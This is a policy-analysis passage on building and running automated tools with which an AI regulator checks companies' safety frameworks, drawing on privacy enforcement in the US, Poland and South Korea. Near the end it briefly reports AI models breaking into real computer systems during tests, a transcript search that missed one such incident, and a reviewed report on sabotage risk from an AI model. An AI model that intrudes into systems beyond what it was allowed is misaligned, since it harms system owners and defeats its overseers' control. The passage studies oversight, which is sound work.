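Privacy regulators' experience with software suggests that enforcement lawyers should help decide what an AI authority's tool looks for before anyone builds it. In the FTC's pilot, officials helped filter the results of software that already existed. If enforcement lawyers had first set out what they would need to prove, the researchers could have recorded the apps' traffic from the start. For AI frameworks, lawyers could begin by asking whether a company can ever break a promise to involve outside experts "where appropriate", and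 which records would show that it had. If they conclude that it can't, finding that wording might justify a letter asking for a firmer commitment, but not an investigation.

An official should also be personally responsible for each finding. Researchers who checked the software's findings on the FTC's nine apps by hand found that some were false, and Poland's consumer office, UOKiK, leaves the decision on each suspicious contract clause to its staff. The responsible official should write down the passage, the legal requirement and why they consider the requirement breached, since the company's lawyers will ask for all three.

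A company flagged by automated analysis may know something that changes the result. One of the few companies that answered PolicyLint's researchers disputed that an e-mail address is always personal information, a legal question the software could not settle. An AI authority should get more replies, because it has legal powers and only a dozen companies to contact. The EU's AI Act already requires the Commission to hear a developer before fining it.

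But a company's reply should not erase the original finding. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and one from March. It published both reviews, explained the differences, and recommended that readers use the review of the version it originally received. An authority could do the same, so the public can tell whether a company had a good answer or rewrote its document after a warning.

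Software also needs a yearly budget. UOKiK's contract-screening tool, ARBUZ, needed considerable upkeep after the office had paid to develop it. An AI authority would have to pay for new accuracy tests whenever the supplier updates its language model, and for newly labelled documents whenever the law changes. The law may change in California, where the government has already recommended going beyond SB 53.

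Finally, the authority should publish what happened to its flags. UOKiK's annual figures do not show how many cases began with a flag from ARBUZ, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tool was worth its cost. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports on critical safety incidents with anonymised, aggregated information, according to DLA Piper. The state could add how many flags officials dismissed, how many a company explained or corrected, and how many led to an investigation. It should also count the violations discovered in other ways, such as through whistleblowers, and check whether the tool had missed them. Otherwise, a tool that raises very few flags could look accurate while missing most problems.

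### Are the tools useful without enforcement?

A tool may be worth having even if it never leads to an enforcement case. Three companies corrected their policies after an e-mail from PolicyLint's researchers, who had no legal powers. South Korea's privacy commission ranks companies' policies and may reduce fines for companies that score well. Published comparisons of AI safety frameworks can likewise help journalists, customers and competitors notice which company has weakened a promise. However, companies may write their documents to satisfy the checklist, and a better score does not show better conduct.

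Companies can also check themselves, and they have records that outsiders lack. AI developers have more to gain from this than the European manufacturer that tried MAPS on its own apps, because so much of the evidence is internal. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No analysis of the company's public documents could have found this gap, but software that regularly compared the promised safeguards with the company's system logs might have found it much sooner.

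Self-checks also miss problems that an outside request can expose. After AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for similar cases and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, carried out by an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents of similar severity.
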